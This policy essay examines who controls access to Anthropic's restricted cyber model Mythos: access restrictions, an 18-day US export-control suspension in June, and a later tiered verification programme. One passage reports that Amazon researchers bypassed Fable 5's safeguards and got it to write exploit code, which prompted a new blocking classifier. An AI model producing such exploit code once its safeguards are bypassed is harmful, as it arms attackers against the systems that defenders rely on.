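The case for restricting access to Mythos at all is strong. Suppose each holder has a one per cent chance per year of misusing the model or letting someone steal access. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 39 per cent with 50 holders and 87 per cent with 200. With millions of holders, some of whom want to commit crimes, misuse is practically certain. Delaying wider access by even a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s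 Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

The results support the argument. Some participating organisations reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of these flaws attackers would otherwise have used, or how many would have been found with other tools. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic also admitted that it was investigating possible unauthorised access to the model.

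None of this establishes that Anthropic should choose who gets access to Mythos. It knew more than anyone about what the model could do, and in April somebody had to choose quickly. But a company in San Francisco can't determine from its knowledge of the model alone which German banks or Indian hospitals most need protection. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026).

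Anthropic also had a commercial interest in who got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was vetting users of its own less restricted model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude through their cloud services, were among the first partners. Their software is so widely used that almost anyone would have included them, so their inclusion is poor evidence of favouritism. But a less obvious candidate couldn't tell whether Anthropic had turned it away because of its security needs or its value as a customer.

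The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, accepts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse those excluded have. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might eventually be the best home for such work.

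### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

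In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a fear that Chinese and Russian intelligence services could use the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, and Anthropic said only that the letter invoked "national security authorities". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters about selling chips to particular buyers in China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter could apply to foreign nationals inside the United States because export law treats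 giving them controlled technology there as a "deemed export".

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tested older and weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, recalling Fable 5 did little to keep that particular ability from anyone. But the government had only days to decide whether the bypass might lead to something worse, and it had good reason not to rely solely on the seller's assurance.

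On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests.

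Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary preview of powerful models, with a classified threshold for which models it covered. Anthropic had cooperated on testing for nearly two years, so the order may not have forced it to promise anything it opposed. But it made these promises just after losing its two best products, so it is hard to say how voluntary the promises were.

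Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order fell short. The complaint is fair, because a secret letter gives a company little to respond to and leaves the public unable to judge the decision. European officials could have made a similar complaint about Project Glasswing, where they had no published procedure for applying and no outside body to hear them. A government needs more justification to order a recall than a company needs to decline a sale, but the German ministry that goes without the model is in much the same position either way.

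### Who has the last word?

The June order showed that the US government can stop an American developer from supplying a model. It did not establish whether the government can force a developer to supply one, which Hegseth had threatened to do under the Defense Production Act but never tried. The government could therefore block access more easily than it could force Anthropic to grant it.

A foreign government needs both Anthropic and Washington to agree before it can get Mythos. Suppose four American developers offer equally good models, and each sale abroad also needs Washington's permission. On Coleman's measure, each developer's power to prevent the foreign government from getting a model is still 1/15, because the other three can replace it. Washington's is 1, however many American developers there are, because it can block every sale. Competition among American developers therefore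 ends a foreign government's dependence on Anthropic, but the government still depends on the United States. To end that dependence, it needs a supplier outside American control or a model whose weights it can download and keep.

LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI was offering the Commission a new model with similar skills in May, while the EU was still pressing Anthropic. This gave the Commission only a partial alternative, since OpenAI is also American. RUSI thinks the June cut-off will push governments to build their own models or rely on open ones, many of them Chinese. Open models have been catching up, though RUSI judged in June that closed models were still better at the hardest kinds of exploitation.

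The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and require access for that purpose, but this would not let a German ministry use Mythos to scan its own systems. During the June suspension, European leaders met Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in France, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order.

Britain had better access than any other foreign government but could not count on keeping it. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic gave no public reason, so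 it is unclear whether the company, the US government or something more ordinary was responsible. The British government pointed out that it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### How Anthropic decides now

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the partner list with a programme that security teams can apply to join (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three tiers include the latest Mythos models. The lowest tier is for defensive work and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Applicants to this tier must prove their identity, describe their work and meet some security requirements. Anthropic aims to answer them within two days.

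The middle tier allows authorised test attacks on an organisation's own systems. A government team applying for it must name its leader, confirm that someone responsible for each system approves the tests, and show evidence of its expertise. The highest tier covers critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic reviews every application for this tier "in collaboration with the US government". A foreign ministry that wants to test its own power grid this way must therefore satisfy both Anthropic and the US government.

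This is a big improvement on April for most applicants, who can now read the criteria. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, and it can narrow or withdraw that access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Since 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in a version of Amazon's cloud built for government work.

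### Answers to the five questions

In April 2026, governments without access to Mythos had no known equivalent. OpenAI was offering an alternative by May, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Governments without access to Mythos could still try to secure their networks by using their own staff and older tools, and by installing patches for flaws that Anthropic's partners had found. However, they could not easily find out how many flaws they were still missing.

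Anthropic chose the first partners to get access to Mythos and defined the defensive work they could do with it. The US government tried to influence the choice of partners, briefly took over decisions about access in June, and now helps review applications for the highest tier of access.

Within hours of receiving the government's order, Anthropic cut off access to Mythos 5 for all customers using it. Its current rules let it withdraw access from a customer it believes has broken its policies.

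Governments that Anthropic did not give access to Mythos had no evident outside body to appeal to and had to lobby the company. Anthropic settled its dispute with the US government by negotiation, so no court ruled on whether the June order was lawful.
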